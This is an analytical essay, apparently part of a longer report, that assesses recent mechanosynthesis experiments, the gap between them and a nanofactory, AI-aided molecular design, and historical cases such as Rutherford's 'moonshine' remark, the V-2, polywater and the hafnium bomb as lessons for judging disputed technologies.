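In September 2023, more than two years before the first CBN results, titotal called this line of research "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all. One reason was that "depositing one measly dimer on a surface turned out to be too hard". CBN has since deposited many dimers (pairs of carbon atoms), although on silicon rather than diamond. The review had suggested that the theorists might have helped experimenters more by also studying silicon.

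### How the inverted microscope works

Researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of an ordinary microscope tip, and those atoms can change whenever the tip touches something. Moriarty had also asked how anyone would use one tool to find another. The CBN team dealt with both problems by swapping the roles of tip and surface.

The researchers' moving probe ends in a clean, flat area of silicon tens of nanometres across. They scatter tall molecules on the surface opposite it. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the flat silicon. The researchers then use the molecules as tools to build on the probe itself.

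*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a pair of carbon atoms under vacuum at 4 K, or about −269°C.

1. They choose a molecule that gives a clear picture, which shows that it is standing upright.
2. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from either side of a groove in the silicon, leaving two unused bonds.
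3. They move away from the building site and raise the voltage until the molecule loses its iodine atom, which makes the carbon pair reactive.
4. They line up the molecule with the two unused bonds, set the voltage to zero, bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again.
5. They take another picture. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper.
6. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

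Only the fourth step is mechanosynthesis, since a voltage drives the two steps before it. But Smalley's objections concerned that fourth step. The carbon has to bond to the silicon while it is still bonded to a germanium atom in the cage, and then the bond to the germanium has to break. If the bond to the silicon breaks instead, the carbon stays on the tool, which is the "sticky fingers" problem.

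Cowie and colleagues calculated that carbon's bond to germanium is only about 1 per cent stronger than its bond to silicon. Nobody could have confidently predicted from those figures alone that the carbon would stay on the silicon, but it usually did. This supports the National Research Council's reluctance to rely on calculations without experiments.

### What the experiments found

The December 2025 paper reported a simpler reaction, in which Barrera and colleagues used the carbon pair to pull a chosen hydrogen atom off silicon without applying a voltage. It worked in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 K. Moriarty had complained in 2005 that nobody had managed even this reaction, the most basic one in *Nanosystems*.

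The May 2026 paper described adding carbon. The researchers built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, and counted how often each step worked:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
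| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of finishing the pattern without a mistake. Nine of the 24 failures happened because the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the silicon instead of leaving its carbon. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, and the longest chain had four.

The researchers identified these structures indirectly, by comparing microscope pictures with simulated ones and checking that the tool had changed in the expected way. The evidence for the carbon pairs is strong, partly because company researchers made what appears to be the same structure from acetylene gas. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is a little weaker because the simulated picture shows a detail that is missing from the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited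 resolution.

In June 2026, Blue, Morin and colleagues reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon, without hydrogen or prepared sites, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials (54 per cent) and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This generally limited planned sequences to about five steps. The high success rates in May therefore depended on preparing the site as well as on the tool.

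They then designed another tool with a carbon atom in place of the germanium and shorter legs. This tool keeps its carbon pair and uses it to remove silicon. It removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K (−196°C), the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms. They once noticed a stray silicon atom and removed that too, which is a simple form of error correction.

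A tool that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score in 100 trials, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the tool never fails.

### Who did the work

All three papers come from one company with a commercial interest in the result. According to a biography of Damian Allis, one of its principal scientists, in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers, so the work partly continues the project that titotal thought had ended.

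It also had much more money than the earlier project. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) records a public investment of 40 million Canadian dollars. Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) describes this as part of a five-year project costing 220 million. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Allis says that the group had replaced journal articles with "lots of patent applications".

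The field looked inactive to someone reading the scientific literature in 2023, although a well-funded project had been running for four years. Chris Phoenix's 2014 estimate of $1 million a year was also badly out of date by then. An analyst who wants to know whether anyone is working on a disputed technology should search patents and government grants as well as journals.

Blue and colleagues declare competing financial interests and patents. They treat the underlying data as company property, though academics can request some of it. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments, and doing so quickly would be difficult because they require custom-built microscopes and specially made molecules.

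Outside comment has been sparse and mostly informal. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, a short article on the technology site Hackaday, Posch (2026) called the May results a step towards molecular assemblers but said they did not yet amount to one. The longest commentary is Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter about cryonics, which is preserving people at low temperature after death in the hope of reviving them. The newsletter's readers have reason to want molecular repair machines, but the commentary still lists independent replication among the things that have not happened yet.

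The results are probably sound. The papers report failures as well as successes, including the poor figure of 54 per cent, and the reactions are plausible extensions of earlier work on silicon. An analyst should still give three papers from one company less weight than three papers from separate laboratories, because a mistake in interpreting the pictures could affect all of them.

### How far this is from a nanofactory

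If every step must succeed and each has the same chance p of doing so, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Small differences in p matter enormously for long sequences:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | effectively zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a part needed a million steps, the error rate per step would have to be below about 7 in 10 million for even half of the parts to come out perfect.

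Error correction could make long sequences possible. If the operator could detect and undo every failure, a step with a 93 per cent success rate would need only 1.08 attempts on average. Sequence length would then be limited only by errors that the operator missed or could not repair. If those happened once in 1,000 steps, a hundred-step sequence would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The inverted microscope makes inspection fairly easy, but the single repair in the June paper is not enough to estimate how many kinds of error can be repaired.

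Inspection also takes time, and the gap is largest in speed. Even at Drexler's rate of a million operations a second, building a kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, or half as many if they placed the atoms in pairs. A microscope performing one operation a minute, a rate chosen only for illustration, would be 60 million times slower than Drexler's device.

The same difference affects how quickly a factory could copy itself, which is the source of much of the danger. Suppose a factory contains 10 billion atoms for every device that places them. If each device placed a million atoms a second, the devices could place enough atoms for another factory in about 2.8 hours. At two atoms a minute, they would need about 9,500 years.

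A factory would also have to reload its tools. In the CBN experiments, each tool is a molecule that delivers one pair of carbon atoms and is then used up, so the 18-atom X took nine of them. Each tool weighs about 20 times as much as the carbon it delivers, so without reloading, making a kilogram of product would use up about 20 kilograms of tools.

Temperature may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Thermal vibration grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, so a tool at room temperature vibrates nearly nine times as far as at 4 K but only about twice as far as at 77 K. The 100 successes at 77 K are therefore encouraging, but they involved removing silicon, and the team placed carbon only at 4 K. The square-root rule also doesn't cover unwanted reactions, which heat makes more frequent, often exponentially.

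### Which objections are weaker now

Smalley's two "fingers" objections have lost most of their remaining force. A tool held a reactive group, put it in a chosen place and released it, without a separate finger for each atom. It did this in a vacuum, so precise chemistry of this kind does not always need an enzyme or a liquid. Biostasis seems right to conclude that, in these limited systems, both objections were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions".

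The laboratory evidence only slightly weakens Smalley's doubt about the number of reliable reactions. The list now includes removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon, attaching carbon to silicon and attaching carbon to carbon. But a nanofactory would need to build stiff, three-dimensional parts, and a four-carbon chain on a surface is far from that. No one has shown that the same tools would work on diamond.

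The inverted microscope largely solves two practical problems that Moriarty raised: knowing what is at the end of a tool and finding one tool with another. His objections about making larger objects and working much faster still stand.

Jones's main doubt was about the step from soft biological machines to hard ones. CBN avoids that step by starting with hard materials, but its manipulator is a laboratory instrument, and a nanofactory needs trillions of microscopic ones. When gene-h (2026) posted *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* on the forum Hacker News, a user with the same name as Jeremy Barton, one of the paper's authors, replied that the "can this be done" science was finished but that scaling up would need "LOTS of manipulators".

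Allis's biography on Somewhereville similarly presents the 2026 results as resolving a question of feasibility. The results do largely settle whether physics allows mechanically guided chemistry, at least for a few reactions. They affect the question of whether anyone can engineer a nanofactory much less, mainly by removing one argument that it is impossible. They hardly change the probability of grey goo, because a machine that needs a vacuum, refrigeration and purified molecules is very far from a free-living replicator.

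### Designing molecular machines with AI

Drexler defends a different route in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an article in his newsletter, AI Prospects. In 1981 he proposed starting with proteins, which are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes. A designed protein could hold reactive molecules in position and so help build better machines. But for decades it was extremely hard to find a chain that would fold into the shape a designer wanted.

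AI has made protein design much easier. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid chain, and newer models propose chains for a desired shape. Drexler writes that the old obstacle "has melted away", but concedes that the series of further developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come. He expects design to become the bottleneck again, and AI to determine how long it lasts.

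The argument is persuasive about the start of the route, but it doesn't establish whether the later steps exist. Proteins are the kind of soft machine that Jones doubted could lead to hard ones. Similarly, titotal asked why a "wiggly" biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. AI can't change whether chemistry allows a nanofactory, though it may help people find out sooner. Better design tools should therefore raise the probability that a nanofactory arrives by a given date, if one is possible, more than the probability that one is possible at all.

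AI might also speed up the microscope route. In 2023 titotal expected only modest help, because people would still have to prepare samples and work out why experiments had failed. AI has become far more capable since then, and some of the laboratory work is now automated. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Their work does not replicate CBN's, but it suggests that a human operator does not have to guide every move.

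In the comments on titotal's review, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the important question was what a million superintelligent AIs could achieve in a few years. Much of their disagreement about feasibility was about diamond-like material. Kokotajlo gave about an 80 per cent chance that a general-purpose nanofactory made of it was possible in principle, while titotal gave 0 to 10 per cent. When they allowed any material, both gave a chance of about 95 per cent or more that some artificial self-replicating system that would outdo existing organisms was possible, although Kokotajlo had a more powerful machine in mind.

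They also disagreed about what would hold such AIs back. Kokotajlo thought the limit might be computing power or experimental data, whereas titotal expected it to be experiments, because exact quantum calculations are too hard and the approximations are unreliable. The CBN results give titotal some support. Even for a single pair of carbon atoms, the calculated bond strengths were too close to show which bond would break, and the researchers had to pull the surfaces apart to find out.

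## Learning from past verdicts: wrongful dismissals and false alarms

The experiments on silicon leave open whether a nanofactory is feasible, so an analyst may look for guidance in older disputes that events have settled, some as wrongful dismissals and others as false alarms. Popular accounts tend to oversimplify these disputes. Often the expert was judging a narrower question than the one people remember, or was wrong about one part of the problem and right about another.

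### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about turning one element into another. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split light atoms by firing fast protons at them. The next day's *Times*, quoted in the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported Rutherford as saying that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

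Other versions appeared within days. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, uses the phrase "the merest moonshine" in the reporter's own summary. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had dashed all such hopes and that scientists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents. (Rutherford had apparently mentioned that chemists knew of some eighty elements.) In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, Rutherford goes further and says that people are unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

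Rutherford was right if he meant only that proton beams would never be a useful source of power, because most of the protons miss the nuclei. The blog compares this to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But if he meant that no method would ever work, as in Eve's version, the first nuclear reactor proved him wrong when it ran in Chicago in December 1942.

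The historian John Jenkin offers a third reading, summarised on the blog. He argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately talked the idea down to delay a terrible weapon. One reader of the blog doubted that an ambitious scientist would do this. But if Jenkin is right, anyone who took the public statement as Rutherford's honest estimate would have been misled. The same problem could arise with nanotechnology, where Richard Smalley worried about the effect of frightening the public.

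Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way round the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep itself going. Two neutrons would become four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴, roughly enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

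Szilard did not know which element would do this. He first suspected beryllium because, judging by its published mass, it had enough energy to break apart. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. Few colleagues were interested, and the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent describing the chain reaction and the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain one. He later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

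By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up too. His last candidate, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He did not yet know that Otto Hahn in Berlin had found that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. A few weeks later Szilard asked the Admiralty to reinstate the patent. An analyst who followed Szilard, the best-informed optimist, would therefore have kept lowering their estimate of the probability of a chain reaction for several years, with good reason each time, until just before news of Hahn's discovery sharply raised it.

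Nobody yet knew whether splitting uranium released more neutrons, but Szilard wanted physicists to keep the subject secret. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi responded, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility." Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

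Szilard told this story about twenty years later, so the exact words may be unreliable. Even if Fermi did say ten per cent, that may have been a reasonable estimate, since events with a ten per cent chance sometimes happen. His mistake was to treat that probability as small enough to ignore, especially when the possibility was cheap to check. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon.

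### How much uranium a bomb needs

Physicists still had good arguments against a bomb. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction in a solid block. Some people had tried adding water, which slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting the rare form, uranium-235. But the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained that any bomb relying on slow neutrons would release only about as much energy as ordinary explosives. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a nucleus, and in that time the hot uranium would burst its container and expand enough to stop the reaction.

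Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, considered a bomb design that others had overlooked, a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, which fast neutrons can split. They estimated that a fast neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres before it hit a nucleus. From this, they calculated that in a sphere with a radius of about 2.1 centimetres, the neutrons gained from splitting atoms would balance those that escaped through the surface. This sphere would weigh about 600 grams, and they thought a kilogram might be enough for a bomb.

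Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235, now put at about 46 kilograms, by a factor of nearly 80. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, traces the error to an overestimate of how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Their critical radius was about a quarter of the true value, and mass grows with the cube of the radius.

They were also too optimistic about thermal diffusion, the method they recommended for separating uranium-235, which uses a temperature difference to concentrate the lighter atoms. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that German scientists abandoned this method in 1941 after it performed much worse than expected. The American thermal diffusion plant raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 to 0.86 per cent.

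But their main conclusion did not depend on exact figures. They estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, a kilogram would take ten days and 46 kilograms about fifteen months, which was still soon enough to matter in a war. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) similarly finds that their estimate of the critical mass was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound.

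German estimates of how much material a bomb needed varied even more. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes a 1942 report to German Army Ordnance that gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, which probably came from Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist. In August 1945, British officers at Farm Hall in England secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine colleagues as they heard about Hiroshima. In the transcripts, which Bernstein and Cassidy present in *Bomb Apologetics*, his colleague Otto Hahn asks Heisenberg why he used to say 50 kilograms and now says two tons.

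Later that evening Heisenberg estimated the size of a bomb, starting from the 80 doublings needed to split a kilogram of uranium. A neutron that moves 6 centimetres in a random direction 80 times will typically end up 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres, from where it began. He took this distance as the bomb's radius and put the bomb's weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, and that the method is also wrong. A chain reaction grows as long as neutrons multiply faster than they escape, which can happen in a much smaller sphere. Heisenberg presented a better calculation eight days later.

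| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Early 1942 | Report to German Army Ordnance | 10–100 kg |
| March 1943 | Scientists at Los Alamos | about 60 kg |
| 6 August 1945 | Heisenberg at Farm Hall | about a ton |
| Today | Modern value | about 46 kg |

The Los Alamos figure comes from *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), which also describes how a more exact theory had lowered it from 200 kilograms.

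The German range from 1942 contains the right answer, while Frisch and Peierls were badly wrong. But their memorandum led the British government to investigate, because it explained how a bomb would work, how to get the material and what the explosion would do. Popp and colleagues argue that nobody gave German officials a comparable explanation, so the officials had no basis for deciding on a large programme. Popp and colleagues disagree with the historian Mark Walker, who thinks German scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had.

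Heisenberg told Hahn that he had "never worked it out" because he didn't believe anyone could get pure uranium-235. Popp and colleagues think he was right that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion and had produced enough uranium for only one bomb by mid-August 1945. But Heisenberg wrongly extended his doubts to the United States, a richer country, and at first suggested that the news from Hiroshima was a bluff.

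### The V-2 rocket

The V-2 is the closest parallel to the nanofactory, because British officials had to decide how seriously to take the rocket while their advisers disagreed about whether it could exist.

The first warning of German rockets came in November 1939, when an anonymous correspondent sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a long account of German weapons research. It mentioned large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked on scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, recalls in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* that many people suspected a German hoax because they thought no one person could know so much. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, Britain then learned almost nothing more about the rockets for three years.

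In 1943 new reports arrived from agents and prisoners. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Duncan Sandys, who led the official inquiry, was fairly certain that the Germans were developing a rocket; Jones was undecided; and Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, was convinced that it was not technically feasible. Cherwell was open to some strange ideas, since in 1939 his Oxford laboratory had sent Szilard a block of beryllium for the neutron experiment.

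Cherwell argued that a long-range rocket would need enormous thrust to take off, and that only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply it, so the rocket would have to be very large. He reasoned that it would then need a conspicuous launcher, such as a gun or a ramp, and there was no sign of one.

The mistake was in the second step, because the V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. A simple formula shows why this mattered. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket gains a speed of

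exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel is gone).

The V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons at launch, including about 9 tons of alcohol and oxygen. With an exhaust speed of about 2 kilometres a second, its theoretical top speed was 2 × ln(13 ÷ 4), or about 2.4 kilometres a second. Gravity and air resistance reduced that to about 1.5.

Cherwell had good reason to doubt the solid-fuel rocket he imagined. Solid fuel burns inside the body of the rocket, which needs a heavy casing to withstand the pressure. If fuel made up only half the weight, the formula would give a speed of 1.4 kilometres a second, or about 0.5 after the same losses. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so this rocket would travel only about a ninth as far.

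The information Cherwell needed was public. The American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and published a paper on the subject in 1936. But even the German army had once shared Cherwell's assumption. In January 1932 Colonel Karl Becker, who ran its rocket research, reported that black powder was the only practical propellant. Captain Walter Dornberger persuaded him to keep working on liquid fuels, and a V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942.

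People who believed in the rocket made large mistakes too. The intelligence report of 26 June 1943, which appears in The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943), put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. Two months later, Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, thought a range of 200 miles was quite possible if the Germans had invented an exceptionally high-energy fuel, but they didn't need such a fuel to reach that range.

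Phillips (2024) notes in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government* that Cherwell and Sandys argued mainly about the weight of the warhead. *Lost In Space*, an article from the Royal Air Force's journal, describes how alarmist estimates of the warheads and the number of attacks worried the Home Secretary. The sceptics had a point about the weight, since the real warhead weighed just under a ton, far less than the ten tons of explosive that Hitler wanted. It could still destroy houses and kill many people.

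Officials acted before the scientists agreed. Jones reasoned that the Germans probably had few rockets so far and that bombing Peenemünde was the only immediate countermeasure. Cherwell ridiculed the idea of a rocket base at a meeting in the Cabinet War Room on 29 June 1943, but planning for a raid went ahead, and bombers attacked in August. The raid made sense even to someone who thought Cherwell was probably right, because Peenemünde was a major weapons station where the Germans were also testing the V-1 flying bomb.

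On 7 September 1944 Sandys announced that the battle of London was over, because Allied troops had overrun the V-1 launching sites in France. The first V-2 hit Chiswick the next day and killed three people. Sandys was right that the rocket was feasible, but he forgot that it could reach London from the Netherlands. Scoring each person simply as right or wrong would hide that Cherwell was wrong about feasibility, many alarmed officials were wrong about severity, and Sandys was wrong about whether the attack would come.

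### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divides mistaken dismissals into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an important one that is still undiscovered.

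The astronomer Simon Newcomb is Clarke's best example of a failure of nerve. In October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb argued that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. If you double every dimension, the wings have four times the area but the machine weighs eight times as much. This is true, but a faster machine gets more lift from each square metre of wing, and engines were becoming lighter. People who mock Newcomb often leave out that he limited his claim to known materials and sources of power, but the Wrights did not need new ones.

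Rutherford's dismissal is closer to a failure of imagination, at least if he meant the broader version of his remark, because nobody knew in 1933 that uranium could split. Cherwell's is harder to classify. He doesn't seem to have considered the facts about liquid fuel, although they were available. By Clarke's definition that is a failure of nerve, even though it would ordinarily be called a failure of imagination.

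The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A wider review may find facts that someone already knows. For example, a reviewer who knew Goddard's work could have quickly corrected Cherwell. But no review can find a fact that is still undiscovered, so the analyst can only leave some probability for surprises. Richard Jones's doubt about the route from soft machines to hard ones seems to depend on undiscovered facts.

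However, Clarke's scheme explains why doubters were wrong only after we know they were. Anyone selling a perpetual motion machine can accuse physicists of lacking imagination. To judge whether the accusation is fair, we also need to look at cases where the doubters were right.

### Polywater

In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water vapour condensing in very thin glass tubes formed a strange liquid. Boris Deryagin, an eminent chemist in Moscow, took over the work. The liquid was thicker and denser than ordinary water, froze at a much lower temperature and boiled at a higher one. In 1969 an American team published the liquid's infrared spectrum, the pattern of infrared light it absorbed. They concluded that water molecules had joined into a polymer, which they called polywater.

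Later that year F. J. Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in a letter to Nature that if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a small amount that escaped might convert the water around it, as a seed crystal makes a solution crystallise. The process might continue until it had converted all the water on Earth. Donahoe regarded polywater as the most dangerous material on the planet, and wanted scientists to handle it like a deadly virus until there was positive evidence that it was safe.

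His reasoning was plausible. If polywater had existed, been more stable than ordinary water, and been able to spread, the danger would have been very serious. But there was already reason to doubt that it met these conditions, because water had been in contact with quartz, the material of many of the tubes, for billions of years without the oceans turning into polywater. Physicists later used similar natural evidence to assess fears about particle colliders.

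The danger disappeared because polywater did not exist. The samples were so tiny that chemists struggled to analyse them. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto found that their samples contained large amounts of sodium and other impurities. Rousseau then showed that the infrared spectrum of polywater closely resembled that of human sweat. Other samples contained material dissolved from the tubes. Deryagin defended his work for several years, but in 1973 he accepted that impurities explained the strange properties.

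Clarke's rule of thumb was that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right. Deryagin, who was distinguished and in his late sixties, was an exception because he was wrong.

Polywater also shows that several laboratories can get the same result and all be wrong. Groups in several countries made the strange liquid because they used similar tubes and had similar problems with contamination. They could not make more than a trace of it, and it lost its properties when they removed the impurities. Similarly, a second laboratory trying to reproduce the carbon structures on silicon might copy an error along with the method, so it would help to confirm the structures with a different kind of measurement.

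### The hafnium bomb

Some atomic nuclei, called isomers, can stay in a high-energy state for years. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years and stores about 2.4 million electronvolts per nucleus, or about 1.3 billion joules per gram, roughly the energy of 300 kilograms of TNT. Normally the energy escapes slowly as gamma rays, but a way to release it all at once could make a powerful bomb small enough to hold in one hand.

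In 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported that they had sped up the process with X-rays from a dental machine. The sample contained less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer, and some of its gamma rays became about 4 per cent more intense. The idea was surprising but not absurd, because experiments had already shown that radiation could trigger an isomer of another metal, tantalum, although that reaction needed X-rays with far more energy.

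A team from three American national laboratories tried again in 2001, using a much more intense X-ray beam at Argonne National Laboratory. If Collins had been right, they should have seen a very large effect, but they saw none. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, nevertheless funded further work and set up a panel to study how to produce the isomer in quantity. Sharon Weinberger tells the story in *Imaginary Weapons* (2006).

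Even if the effect had been real, a bomb would have needed some way to trigger almost all the hafnium nuclei together, because nothing in Collins's result suggested that one nucleus would set off another. In uranium, each split nucleus releases the neutrons that split the next ones. DARPA was paying to study production before anyone had reliably shown that the material was worth producing.

No one disputed how much energy the isomer stored, and this may have made the bomb seem more plausible than it was. People could easily make a similar mistake about nanofactories. Calculations of what a nanofactory could make, or how quickly it could copy itself, may be correct without making it any more likely that someone can build one.

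### The death ray

In the 1920s and 1930s several inventors claimed to have a ray that could stop engines or kill people at a distance. British officials were worried about German bombers, and in January 1935 Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, asked the radio expert Robert Watson-Watt whether such a weapon was possible. Watson-Watt asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of five kilometres. He did not mention death rays, but Wilkins guessed that the water stood for the blood in a person's body.

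Heating that much water by 7°F takes about 74,000 joules. If the target absorbed everything falling on one square metre for ten minutes, the ray would need to deliver about 120 watts per square metre. A transmitter that spread its power evenly over half a sphere with a radius of five kilometres would have to supply nearly 20 billion watts. An aerial that concentrated the power a hundredfold would reduce this to about 200 million watts, but the strongest broadcasting stations of the time transmitted about half a million. A metal aircraft would also shield its crew.

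Wilkins told Watson-Watt that the weapon was out of the question. When Watson-Watt asked what else might help, Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing their radio signals. Radio waves too weak to harm a bomber might still be used to detect it, since a receiver can pick up an extremely weak echo. On 26 February 1935 the two men tested the idea with a BBC transmitter at Daventry and detected a bomber about eight miles away. This led to the chain of radar stations that helped to defend Britain in 1940.

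Wilkins and Cherwell both relied on short calculations, but Wilkins's covered more possible designs. Cherwell assumed a particular fuel, and his argument failed when the Germans used another. Wilkins calculated how much power would have to reach the target, a requirement that any radio death ray would have to meet. His calculation did not rule out other kinds of beam weapon. Armed forces now have lasers that can destroy drones, but these use light, which is much easier to concentrate than radio waves, and they burn a small spot on the target instead of heating the pilot.

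### What separated the cases

The cases suggest that it helps to know whether other people can reproduce a disputed technology's central effect and whether anything similar exists in nature.

| Case | Could others reproduce the central effect? | Was there an example in nature? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Yes, from 1939 | Radioactivity released energy, but nobody knew of a natural chain reaction |
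| V-2 | Yes, small liquid-fuelled rockets had flown | No |
| Aeroplane | Yes, gliders had flown | Birds |
| Polywater | Only in tiny, impure samples | No |
| Hafnium bomb | No | No |
| Death ray | No | No |
| Nanofactory | One company has made bonds mechanically, but no outside laboratory has repeated the work | Cells, which are only roughly similar |

Reproducible effects seem the more useful sign that a technology is feasible. For all the technologies that worked, researchers found such an effect before the technology was finished, although in the atomic case they found it more than five years after Rutherford's speech. The lack of an effect therefore doesn't prove that a technology is impossible, especially if few people have looked for one.

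Examples in nature are less reliable. The V-2 had no natural counterpart. A natural nuclear chain reaction took place in uranium deposits in Gabon about two billion years ago, but scientists discovered it only in 1972. An example may also be too different to help. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, but not that a machine can carry passengers across an ocean. Cells are similarly weak evidence for nanofactories.

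Rutherford, Cherwell and the physicists who rejected a slow-neutron bomb had good objections to particular designs, but other people then used different ones. The critics of polywater and the hafnium bomb checked the evidence and found that the effect was missing or had another cause. Smalley's "fingers" objections seem closer to those of the first group, because they applied to a machine that Drexler said he had never proposed. Philip Moriarty's questions about speed, error correction and the range of materials deserve more weight because they address the actual proposal.

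A bad argument against a technology doesn't make the technology feasible. Heisenberg's calculation of the critical mass was badly wrong, but even with the right figure Germany could not have built a uranium bomb before the war ended. Similarly, nobody would know how to build a nanofactory even if Smalley had never argued against the idea.

Six historical cases are also far too few to establish a pattern. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with feasibility and appears at random in three of the six. The chance that it appears in exactly the three technologies that worked is 1 in 20. A historian who already knows how each case ended can easily think of ten such features. If they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one appears in exactly the three that worked is about 40 per cent.

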